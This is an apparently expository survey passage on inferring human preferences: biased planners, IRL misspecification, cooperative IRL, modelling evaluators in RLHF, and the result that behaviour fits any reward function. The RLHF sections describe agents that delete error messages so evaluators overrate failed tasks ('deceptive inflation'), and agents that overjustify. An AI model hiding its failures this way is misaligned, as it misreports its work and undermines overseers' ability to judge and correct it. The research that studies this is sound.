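The researchers tested both versions on simulated people moving around small grid mazes. The simulations used six kinds of planner: an optimal one, two hyperbolic discounters, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one that was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one that was underconfident. Each came with and without random noise. The score was the reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred preferences, as a percentage of the maximum.

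Averaged over all twelve, scores were higher when the biases were learned than when the wrong ones were assumed. Learning the biases scored 89.5 percent with some known rewards and 86.4 percent with the optimal starting point. The same kind of network scored 79.7 percent when it assumed noisy choice and 67 percent when it assumed perfect rationality.

However, the neural network was only an approximate planner, and this lowered scores more than learning raised them. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1 percent, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also scored between 87.5 and 98.9 percent on people with consistent biases, although it didn't account for those biases. This probably reflects the mazes more than human biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works whenever the person eventually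 reaches the best square, as most of the biased simulated people seem to have done. But the exact algorithm scored 8.7 percent when the person was optimal except for random noise.

The appendix contains a result that bears directly on Christiano's argument. The researchers also measured how well each method predicted the person's moves after they had rearranged the walls of the maze. These are the figures for the optimal person:

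| Method | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner that started as optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that best predicted the person's moves learned almost nothing about what she wanted, so choosing a method by its predictions would have meant choosing the worst one for inferring her preferences. The exact algorithm's low figure is less serious than it looks, because several moves are often equally good and a method is penalized for choosing a different one from hers.

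The experiments used simulated people in toy problems. Better networks would reduce the errors caused by approximate planning, but the extra assumptions would still be necessary. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks very strong, since someone may be overconfident about deadlines and overcautious about money. They recommend a compromise that combines learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

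Filan asked whether these biases might be a reason to fall back on the noisy-choice rule, which assumes little. Shah said he had come to mostly agree. The rule gives every action some probability and gives better actions more, which is most of what one needs. But it goes wrong when a person makes the same mistake every time. If the commuter always takes the wrong turning, the only explanations under the rule are that she made a very unlikely series of random errors or that she likes that street, and the inference will usually be that she likes it.

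Biases can sometimes make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who can try for either of two rewards but might fall into a hole. If she is rational, she stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. If she is an optimist, she takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more. But an observer has to know that she is an optimist to benefit from this, because otherwise her recklessness might look like indifference to the hole.

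### Which wrong assumptions do damage

Every model of how a real person behaves is wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors a system can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that a person chooses actions by one rule while the system assumes another. They ask whether the system, given unlimited data, still learns a good enough reward. Their weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one. Their stronger standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the system can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

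A system that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee by either standard if the person departs from the model at all. The noisy-choice rule meets the weaker standard whenever the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. If the commuter takes the best route on 60 percent of mornings, it doesn't matter how she divides the other 40 percent among the alternatives. The rule meets the stronger standard only if its sole error is the value of β. Likewise, a third common model, which assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, meets the stronger standard only if its sole error is the size of that bonus.

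The noisy-choice rule cannot handle procrastination. On each of the first eight days, Alice waits when the best action is to work. The rule can handle occasional lapses, even if they follow a pattern, but not a mistake she usually makes.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose Alice takes one free coffee today over two in ten days. If she discounts by 10 percent a day, the two coffees are worth only 0.7 of a coffee to her now, and her choice makes sense. A system that assumes she discounts by 1 percent a day values them at 1.8 coffees, so it has to conclude that she dislikes something about the later offer. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily.

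The models are also not robust to wrong assumptions about where actions lead, and the closed café can be seen as an example. Alice planned on the assumption that walking to the café usually ends in coffee. A system that assumes she planned for the actual world, where the walk ends at a locked door, is wrong about the choice she thought she was making.

These negative results are strict because they require the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one. If the assumed discount rate is only slightly off, the recommendations will presumably be nearly right, but Skalse and Abate leave that case to later work. Knowing something about the reward in advance can also help. For instance, if only one event carries reward, a wrong discount rate doesn't change which policy is best.

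Another response is to assume less about how people err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best she could do. The method keeps every reward function under which her behaviour stays within that limit, rather than choosing one. In the café example, if Alice wanted coffee and knew the café was closed, going there was 0.2 worse for her than staying at home. A limit of 0.3 would keep coffee as a possibility, and a limit of 0.1 would rule it out. This avoids a detailed error model, but somebody still has to set the limit, and a generous one may leave so many possibilities that the system learns little.

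### Beliefs, attention and practice

The café calculation assumed that the system knew Alice's belief, but in practice the system would have to infer it too. Evans and colleagues did this for simple scenes with a few restaurants. Most methods instead assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that even recent methods that never explicitly model the environment make this assumption. These methods learn from records of what happened after each action, and so implicitly assume that the person expected those outcomes.

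When researchers already know what someone wants, they can use that person's behaviour to infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025). We can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so where she aims reveals how likely she thinks each kind of serve is to succeed. Anderson and colleagues argue that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. Few situations outside sport have such a clear goal. A system could perhaps learn from games how people form beliefs and apply this elsewhere, but it would then depend on Shah and colleagues' assumption that people think alike in both settings.

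People also overlook things they know. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates drivers on a small grid with patches of ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Some of the drivers tend to ignore the ice when they plan, so they drive over it. The researchers show that a standard IRL method isn't guaranteed to recover these drivers' behaviour, even when it can allow for factors such as random errors, a different discount rate and a special reward for driving on ice between cones.

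Their alternative estimates how strongly each driver tends to ignore each type of object. A driver who overlooked the ice would want a warning, but one who enjoyed sliding on it would find the warning annoying. The researchers validated the method on simulated drivers whose lapses had the form it assumes. This is a reasonable first step, but real drivers would be a harder test.

Finally, people may choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many genres of film before settling on thrillers. A system that treated all her choices alike would count her early experiments as preferences. How much it can infer about her preferences depends on how she learns them.

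Suppose we know only that her average loss from not choosing the best option approaches zero over time. The researchers prove that an observer can then identify what she likes best but can't in general learn how she ranks the rest. If she watches only thrillers, for example, she may hate comedies or like them almost as much, and her choices would be the same either way.

An observer can learn more if the viewer follows the noisy-choice rule and her estimates of her own enjoyment become accurate over time. She will then still watch an occasional comedy, and how often she does indicates how much she likes comedies. The observer can recover the rewards from the logarithms of her choice counts, with an error that shrinks as she learns. Her mistakes therefore help the observer learn about the options she usually rejects.

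Both results assume that she eventually learns. That seems reasonable for films, but less so for the Chicago commuters who expected to enjoy the train more if they sat alone. A commuter who never talks to a stranger never finds out that she was wrong, and an observer who waits for her choices to settle will conclude that she likes silence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that their noisy chooser isn't a realistic model of limited human reasoning, because she would have to know the exact value of every option to follow the rule exactly.

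### A goal that only one player knows

In all these examples, the system watches someone who takes no notice of it. If Alice knows that a robot is trying to learn what she wants, she can help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward, so the robot does best by finding out what she wants, and asking her a question can be worth a short delay.

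The game also changes how the human should behave. Suppose Alice values coffee from a distant café at 1 and coffee from a nearby café at 0.8, but the walk subtracts 0.4 for the distant café and 0.1 for the nearby one. On her own, she should go to the nearby café, for a total of 0.7 instead of 0.6. Now suppose a robot is watching and will fetch her next 20 coffees from whichever café she visits today. She should then walk to the distant one, because she loses 0.1 today but gains 0.2 on each of the 20 coffees, or 4 in all.

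Ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as she would if nobody were watching. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this isn't always best for the human and robot together. To do as well as possible, the human may need to teach actively and the robot to learn actively. The robot also has to recognise that the human is teaching. If it assumed Alice was acting only for herself, it might infer from her trip to the distant café that she enjoys long walks.

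The original way of solving the game was impractical for all but small problems, because the number of options grew exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method also drops the requirement that the human be rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and she got more reward as a result.

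Cooperation gives the robot better evidence, but the robot still needs a model of how Alice's preferences lead to her actions, including the actions she takes to teach it. If she misjudges what the robot will learn from her, or teaches it a flattering version of her preferences, it will infer the wrong preferences unless its model accounts for this.

Steiner's more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot already knows who the other player is. The robot's designers have to tell it that a certain stream of data comes from an agent with goals, and fix in advance how it models that agent. But the data has other causes too. If the robot learns from Alice's text messages, for example, those depend on her wants, but also on her phone's autocorrect, the advertisements she has just seen and the sister who sometimes borrows the phone. A robot that could model all of this might treat the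 whole combination as the other player and infer preferences for it instead of for Alice. Predicting the messages better wouldn't correct this error, because a model of the combination predicts them better than a model of Alice alone. The robot would need to pick out Alice as people do, as one person with wants of her own, and use that description of her when deciding what to do.

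## Reading human feedback through a model of the evaluator

A person who rates an AI's work can only rate what she thinks happened, so her ratings depend on her beliefs. A system that models those beliefs can treat each rating as a report of how good she believed the result was, and infer from it what she values.

### A clean log

Suppose an AI agent carries out tasks on a company's computers, and an evaluator called Clara rates each task after reading a log. She cares only whether the agent completed the task. If the log contains an error, she is certain that the task failed, and rates it −1. If the log contains no errors, she is 80 percent sure that the task succeeded, and rates it 0.6.

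Write s for the value she puts on success and f for the value she puts on failure. If her rating is the value she expects, given her beliefs, then

0.8·s + 0.2·f = 0.6 and f = −1,

so s = (0.6 + 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.

Suppose the agent fails at a task and deletes the error message. An imitator predicts that Clara will give the clean log 0.6. A modeller has worked out what she thinks of failures, and if it knows this task failed, it gives a score of −1.

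| What happened | What Clara sees | Imitator's score | Modeller's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task succeeds | Clean log | 0.6 | 1 |
| The task fails | Error log | −1 | −1 |
| The task fails and the agent deletes the error | Clean log | 0.6 | −1 |

An agent trained on the imitator's scores is rewarded as much for deleting its error messages as for fixing the errors, whereas training on the modeller's scores gives it no reward for deleting them.

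Comparisons work the same way, but they reveal only differences in value. Clara's ratings of the two logs differ by 1.6. She thinks success is 80 percentage points more likely when the log is clean, so the difference in value between success and failure is 1.6 / 0.8, or 2.

The calculation uses Clara's belief, whether or not it is accurate. If the agent starts hiding its errors, a clean log might mean success only half the time, but 80 percent is still the right number for interpreting Clara's ratings as long as she believes it. If she becomes suspicious and rates clean logs lower, the system has to recognise that her beliefs have changed rather than her values.

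### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Earlier theory of RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything relevant. If they do, enough comparisons reveal how much they value each possible course of events, up to a constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when evaluators see less. For example, someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages it read. In the paper's model, the evaluator still follows the noisy-choice rule, but she compares the values she expects given her beliefs about what happened.

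In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then a second package that depends on it. It can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. If she isn't suspicious enough, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes her overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and so looks better to her.

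Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message, so the evaluator suspects that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print a long report that she would rather not read. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent corrects her underestimate of its work but satisfies her preferences less well.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained the two failures to Filan with the example of a boy who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch would be deceptive inflation. Overjustification would be repeatedly carrying his broom through the living room, where his parents are trying to watch television, so that they see him working. Filan suggested that overjustification could help people who worry about what their AI is doing, since it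 keeps them informed.

Lang and colleagues prove that the policy RLHF scores highest must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if three conditions hold: what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, that policy isn't truly the best, and RLHF gives the truly best policy a lower score. Emmons says the definitions of these two failures deliberately leave out the agent's reasoning, because an agent can learn this behaviour by trial and error.

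The researchers then gave the learner a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs and tested it on four versions of the installation examples where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine the evaluator's values. This was also true in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The researchers simulated the evaluator and specified its beliefs, so these tests show only that the calculation can work.

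### Values that the feedback leaves open

A correct model of Clara's beliefs may still leave her values undetermined. Suppose the agent can switch off error messages and then succeed anyway, and that Clara may value this differently from an ordinary success. When she sees a clean log, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an ordinary success, a 30 percent chance of a success with messages switched off, and a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure. Writing h for the value of success with messages off, her rating of 0.6 now means that

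0.5·s + 0.3·h + 0.2·(−1) = 0.6.

The values s = 1 and h = 1 fit, but so do s = 0.4 and h = 2. A system that chose the second pair would switch off error messages every time, even though its model of her beliefs was exactly right. More ratings of the same logs wouldn't help, because both kinds of success look the same to her.

Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the possible changes in value that would leave all the feedback the same. They prove that comparisons determine the values, up to a constant, only when there is no ambiguity. They also construct a case in which some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. A system that models the evaluator therefore needs a way to choose among the values that fit, or to act cautiously when it can't.

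Clara also can't have a probability for every possible state of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe an evaluator who thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Their *human belief model* specifies how much of each feature every behaviour really has and how much the evaluator believes it has. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the values she puts on the features, then

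apparent value = R₁ × believed amount of feature 1 + R₂ × believed amount of feature 2 + …

real value = R₁ × actual amount of feature 1 + R₂ × actual amount of feature 2 + …

The evaluator's feedback depends on the apparent value. The learner uses that feedback to find R₁, R₂ and so on, and puts them into the formula for the real value. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback is always enough to determine the real value of every behaviour.

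One of their examples is a vulnerability in code that the evaluator doesn't detect. If she never notices such vulnerabilities, the amount she believes is present is zero in every program she sees, and she gives the same ratings however much she would mind it. One simpler program where she does notice the vulnerability can be enough to infer how much she minds. Suppose she rates a working program 1 and a similar program with an obvious vulnerability −4. The vulnerability then subtracts 5, and the system can apply this figure to programs where she misses it. But this assumes that the vulnerability matters equally in both programs, which would be wrong if one handles payments and the other only draws a chart.

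Lang and Forré also show that the assumed belief model only has to *cover* the true one, not match it exactly. Covering means that whatever the evaluator's values are, some choice of values in the assumed model gives both the right apparent values and the right real values. If the assumed model is also complete, the feedback leads to the right answer. For example, a model may include features that the evaluator doesn't care about, since those features can have a value of zero. However, each extra feature adds another number for the feedback to determine, so a model broad enough to cover the truth may no longer be complete.

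Nobody could write by hand a model of the evaluator that covers everything an AI might do. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, by adapting its internal representations to mimic what the evaluator believes. A learner could use these adapted representations to infer values from the evaluator's ratings, then apply those values to the representations of a model that had seen everything. The proposal is speculative. It relies on the foundation model having features that correspond to the features people care about, and on the adaptation capturing the evaluator's misunderstandings without changing what the features represent.

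### When the model of the evaluator is wrong

If a system models Clara as 90 percent sure of success after a clean log, it will infer that success is worth (0.6 + 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.78. This value is too low, but it is far above −1, so the system will still prefer success. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, if there is no ambiguity.

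The harder it is for the evaluator to distinguish the outcomes, the smaller the errors in the model of her beliefs have to be. Suppose the logs are harder to read, so that a tidy log leaves Clara 55 percent sure of success and a messy one leaves her 45 percent sure. If success is worth 1 to her and failure −1, she rates the logs 0.1 and −0.1. A system with a correct model of her beliefs divides the difference in ratings, 0.2, by the difference in probabilities, 0.10, and correctly infers that she values success 2 points above failure. If the model puts her confidence after the messy log at 50 percent, the system divides by 0.05 and gets 4. If the model puts it at 60 percent, the system divides by −0.05 and gets −4, wrongly inferring that she prefers failure.

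So far the system has known what really happened, but often it would have to infer that too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that uses an imperfect model to estimate the hidden state of the world, which might include a user's goals. They derive a limit on the error in the learned reward. Part of that limit shrinks as people make more comparisons, but the part due to the imperfect model doesn't. The analysis covers the learner's mistakes about the world but not the evaluator's. In Clara's case, the system could both misjudge what she believed and fail to notice that the task had failed.

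### Getting people to fit the model

One can try to make evaluators behave more like the model of them, instead of improving the model. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket and wins, while his brother sensibly keeps his money. If people are asked who had the better evening, some will judge the outcome and choose the winner, while others will judge the decision and choose the brother. An algorithm that assumes everyone is judging outcomes may infer that people who choose the brother don't care much about winning money.

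Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested ways to move people towards one of two preference models. Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery vehicle drives around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for coins and for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Under one model, people favour the route that collected more points, while under the other, the *regret* model, they favour the route whose choices came closer to the best available. Because the researchers had set the scoring, they could check whether an algorithm recovered it from the comparisons.

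| Intervention | People in each group | Towards judging points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the points or regret for each route | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people to use the model | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

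Showing people the figures isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires already knowing the reward. Rewording the question is the easiest method to use. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. They think learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out, which could explain why the training didn't carry over. People without training already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions, so training had less room to shift their judgments.

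Wording can have effects that nobody intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with", to get people to consider both the points on the route and where the vehicle ended up. The intended shift wasn't statistically significant, but people moved significantly towards judging decisions.

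When people's choices agreed more with the model, the algorithm usually learned a better reward, but not always. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge points and tested them in the same game, their choices fitted the model better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from them. The researchers attribute this to the points model, under which the comparisons may not contain enough information to identify the reward.

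They say that their interventions change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is reasonable for the game, where the reward was a scoring rule that everyone had just learned. For the same reason, the experiments can't show what would happen to preferences that people already had. If a person knows what she thinks about lotteries, a clearer question will help her say it. But if somebody trains readers to choose the goldfish poem with the more regular metre, their choices will fit a model based on metre very well, even if none of them cared about metre before.

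One could test for this by asking the readers to choose freely some weeks later. If they go back to their old choices, the training probably affected only their answers. If they don't, the training may have changed their taste or taught them to notice something they would have liked all along, and their choices alone won't show which.

People may also adjust their answers without any prompting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that feedback is better understood as survey answers than as a direct observation of stable preferences. A model of the evaluator would therefore have to include her beliefs about what her answer is for as well as about what happened.

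### Detecting a bias

A system could also try to learn an evaluator's biases from her behaviour. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns from the results. An observer sees only her choices.

Suppose one café serves good coffee on 80 percent of visits and another on 60 percent, but Alice recognizes only half of the good coffees as good. She then experiences good coffee on 40 percent of visits to the first café and 30 percent of visits to the second. Someone with accurate perception, choosing between cafés that really do serve good coffee 40 percent and 30 percent of the time, would behave exactly as Alice does. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish two such people using only their choices, however many choices it is given. In their simulations, standard classifiers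 were right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

This confusion is harmless if the system only has to recommend one of the two cafés, because the better café still looks better to Alice. It matters more if the system has to estimate how satisfied she is, or whether she would be better off making coffee at home.

Confirmation bias can do more damage. A user who already expects an option to be good is more likely to experience a bad result from it as a good one, so she may stay with a worse option forever. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased users by choosing worse options.

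An observer can detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would give up. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two types of user apart about 95 percent of the time, if both were equally common. A gentler method made an option fail only when the user had chosen it freely. This took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1.

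Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests with consenting participants and real counter-evidence. An observer also learns nothing from forced failures about a user like Alice who overlooks good coffees, since a bad coffee would look bad to her with or without this bias. Nobody yet knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

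The test also depends on knowing what the user wants from the option. If Alice goes to the café for the company, she may well keep going despite 16 bad coffees, and the test will classify her as fooling herself about the coffee. This problem doesn't arise in the simulations because the simulated users have no other motives.

### Choosing what to ask

Asking questions is a milder kind of intervention, and some questions separate a person's wants from her limitations better than others. A programmer might reject an AI's rewrite of her code because she doesn't want it, or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model both reasons:

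P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·(gain − ρ·difficulty))).

The gain is how much better the programmer would find the new version, ρ measures how much the difficulty of checking puts her off, and κ measures how decisively she responds. In one of their illustrations, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, and a change of size d brings a gain of d and a checking difficulty of d². She accepts a change of size 1 about 62 percent of the time, one of size 2 half the time, and one of size 3 only 18 percent of the time.

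An assistant designed only to predict and obtain acceptance would keep proposing small changes. These reveal little about ρ because everyone can check them easily. A huge change also reveals little, because she would almost certainly reject it whatever the value of ρ. In this illustration, the most informative change has a size of about 3, although she will probably reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when difficulty eventually outgrows the gain, the proposal that reveals the most about ρ is always one the user is more likely to reject than accept.

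They also built an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each response. In simulations where changes were hard to check, it reached the user's goal in 51.5 percent of runs, compared with 21.5 percent for the best alternative that planned only one ahead. When changes were easier to check, the extra planning brought no benefit. The simulated users followed the formula the assistant assumed, so the results don't show how well it would work with a programmer who rejects changes for some other reason, such as pride in her own code.

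Questions can also target what a person neglected to show. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. An ordinary learner might infer that she doesn't mind the robot coming close to people. The paper's robot uses an earlier method to identify the features she neglected, discards its inferences about them, and asks her to compare routes that differ in those features. It can also tell her which features to concentrate on.

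In simulations without these instructions, the method beat the standard one by 13 percent on average after five questions, and by 30.8 percent in the best case. In a study with 12 people, better questions and instructions about what to focus on each improved the learned reward. But the researchers had told the participants the robot's objectives and given the robot the correct list of neglected features. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in that list would carry over into what the robot learns.

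Telling people what to concentrate on also changes the question they are answering. Someone who compares two routes only by their distance from people doesn't show how she would trade that distance against the laptop's safety. The robot's model allows for this by assuming that she ignored everything else, so it will misinterpret her answer if she also considered the laptop. In the simulations, when demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the instructions helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature, and another liked balancing the features herself.

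### Where the model of the evaluator comes from

Clara's ratings of 0.6 and −1 fit a belief of 80 percent and a value of 1 for success, but they fit equally well with a belief of 100 percent and a value of 0.6, or a belief of 50 percent and a value of 2.2. As with Christiano's complete table of a person's behaviour, we can't tell which is right by making more accurate predictions.

The system could ask Clara how sure she was, but her answer would be another judgement, and she might not want to admit that she had barely read the log. Letting her investigate some tasks fully would be better. If she gives 1 to successes she has verified and −1 to failures she has verified, then a rating of 0.6 for a clean log implies that she was 80 percent sure the task had succeeded. Lang and colleagues mention the related option of combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many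 cheap ones based on partial information.

This works only if Clara can verify some tasks and thinks about the others in a similar way. On tasks too complicated for anyone to check, the system would need another account of what happened. It could ask the AI that did the work, but the developers would face the SmartVault problem of getting that AI to report what it knows.

Another possible check is to show people what the system has inferred about them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an interface that puts a preference model's inferences from each choice into words. In one version, people confirm or remove each inference, and in another, they can assign it to a different category. The system then uses these corrections when it estimates their preferences. If it had concluded that Clara likes short logs, she could remove that inference. But she couldn't correct a mistake about what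 a clean log means if she made the same mistake herself.

Lang and Forré point out that a belief model can also be trivially simple. Its only feature could be how good each behaviour is by the evaluator's own values. The model's builder would then have almost nothing left to learn from her feedback, but would have to know her values already. A useful model needs features that people can check without first knowing what Clara wants. Whether a task succeeded is one such feature, because anyone with access to the computer can find out.

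## Whether preferences are facts beyond human interpretation

A modeller should be right about what Alice wants where Ben is wrong, but it isn't obvious what would make its answer correct. Alice can refute a prediction of her behaviour by doing something else. A claim about what she wants is harder to refute, because Christiano's complete table of her behaviour fits more than one account of her wants and mistakes. Which account is correct might depend on some further fact about Alice or on how people interpret one another, or there might be nothing that settles it.

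### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone determines little about a person's preferences. They suppose that an observer knows a person's whole policy, π, and wants to split it into a reward function R and a planner p, as Shah and colleagues did. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward function into her policy.

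For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Alice might want coffee, a walk, or the café to burn down, and for each of these wants, some way of planning leads to exactly what she does.

Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Description of Alice | Reward function | Planner |
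|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Does the opposite of what she wants | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 for everything | Does what Alice does, whatever the rewards |

Suppose Alice tries the door of a café, finds it locked, and goes home. If she is fully rational, in the sense that she always does what she wants, then she wanted to try a locked door and go home. If she always does the opposite of what she wants, she wanted to avoid both. If she wants nothing, she had no preference either way. Each description predicts her behaviour perfectly, and so does the sensible one, that she wanted a coffee and thought the café was open.

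Watching Alice in more situations can't rule any of these out, because π already covers every situation. An assistant also can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

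### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy takes 10,000 bits. Any pair that fits yields the policy when its planner is applied to its reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. The pair in which Alice wants nothing adds only an instruction to ignore the rewards, which might take 50 bits. The sensible pair has to reproduce her whole policy too, and also specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. If specifying the mistakes takes another 500 bits, the sensible pair is 450 bits longer than the other. A common way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each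 extra bit, which would make the sensible pair 2⁴⁵⁰ times less likely from the start.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three odd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They give reasons to think the sensible pair is longer, but this is only a conjecture. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description would have to include the size of this error for each person and product. Observers also disagree about where to draw the line between preferences and errors. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so any line contains information about the person who drew it.

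One of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few bits, so an Alice who wants coffee is about as simple to describe as an Alice who wants to avoid coffee and reliably acts against her own wishes. We can't use Occam's razor to tell which of them she is.

A commenter objected to Armstrong that goals do make behaviour simpler to describe. When two hockey teams change ends, someone who describes the players by what they want only has to change which net each team attacks. This seems right, and the shortest program for Alice's policy may well contain something that works like a want for coffee. But the program's length doesn't identify that part as her want, because one can put the whole program, including that part, inside the planner and say that she wants nothing.

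Knowing what a person is thinking might reveal more about her preferences than watching what she does. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. The cards make this unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants money, she is relying on the cards and expects to win. If she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him with a big win, she is relying on his confidence and expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call.

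If Alice were a program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. This would work only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stood for that, and brains don't have labelled variables. Watching her play when she knows her opponent's cards would also help, but to conclude anything from that, an observer must already assume a good deal about how people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because we can't get them from observation alone. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

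### People interpret one another alike

People usually agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposes giving an AI the same assumptions. Most people would agree that someone who turns red, shouts and punches you is probably angry with you, and that someone who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. The angry or trusting person would usually agree too. Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection tends toward simple solutions, so people all have much the same mental machinery for interpreting others and use it on themselves as well.

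He then adds the premise that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that person's preferences and rationality. Surveys could show that people's interpretations agree, but showing that they are informative about preferences would require an independent way of knowing what people want, and by the theorem, behaviour can't provide one. Given the premise, an AI can reject the three odd descriptions of Alice because hardly anyone would interpret her in those ways.

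In the café example, Ben couldn't see the door, so his verdict is almost no evidence about Alice. But if someone asked him what people want when they try a café door, he would say coffee. So the premise holds here only if "informative" describes Ben's way of interpreting people rather than each verdict he gives.

Groups that observers routinely misread are a harder test. *Dehumanisation errors*, also by Armstrong, points out that people see groups they don't belong to as more uniform, coherent and organised than they are. Suppose a whole town believes that the market traders raised their prices as part of a plan, while each trader says he did it because his supplier charged him more. The townspeople may all be making the same mistake. The premise also makes the traders' accounts of themselves informative, but it doesn't determine how to weigh them against the townspeople's, and counting opinions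 would favour the larger group.

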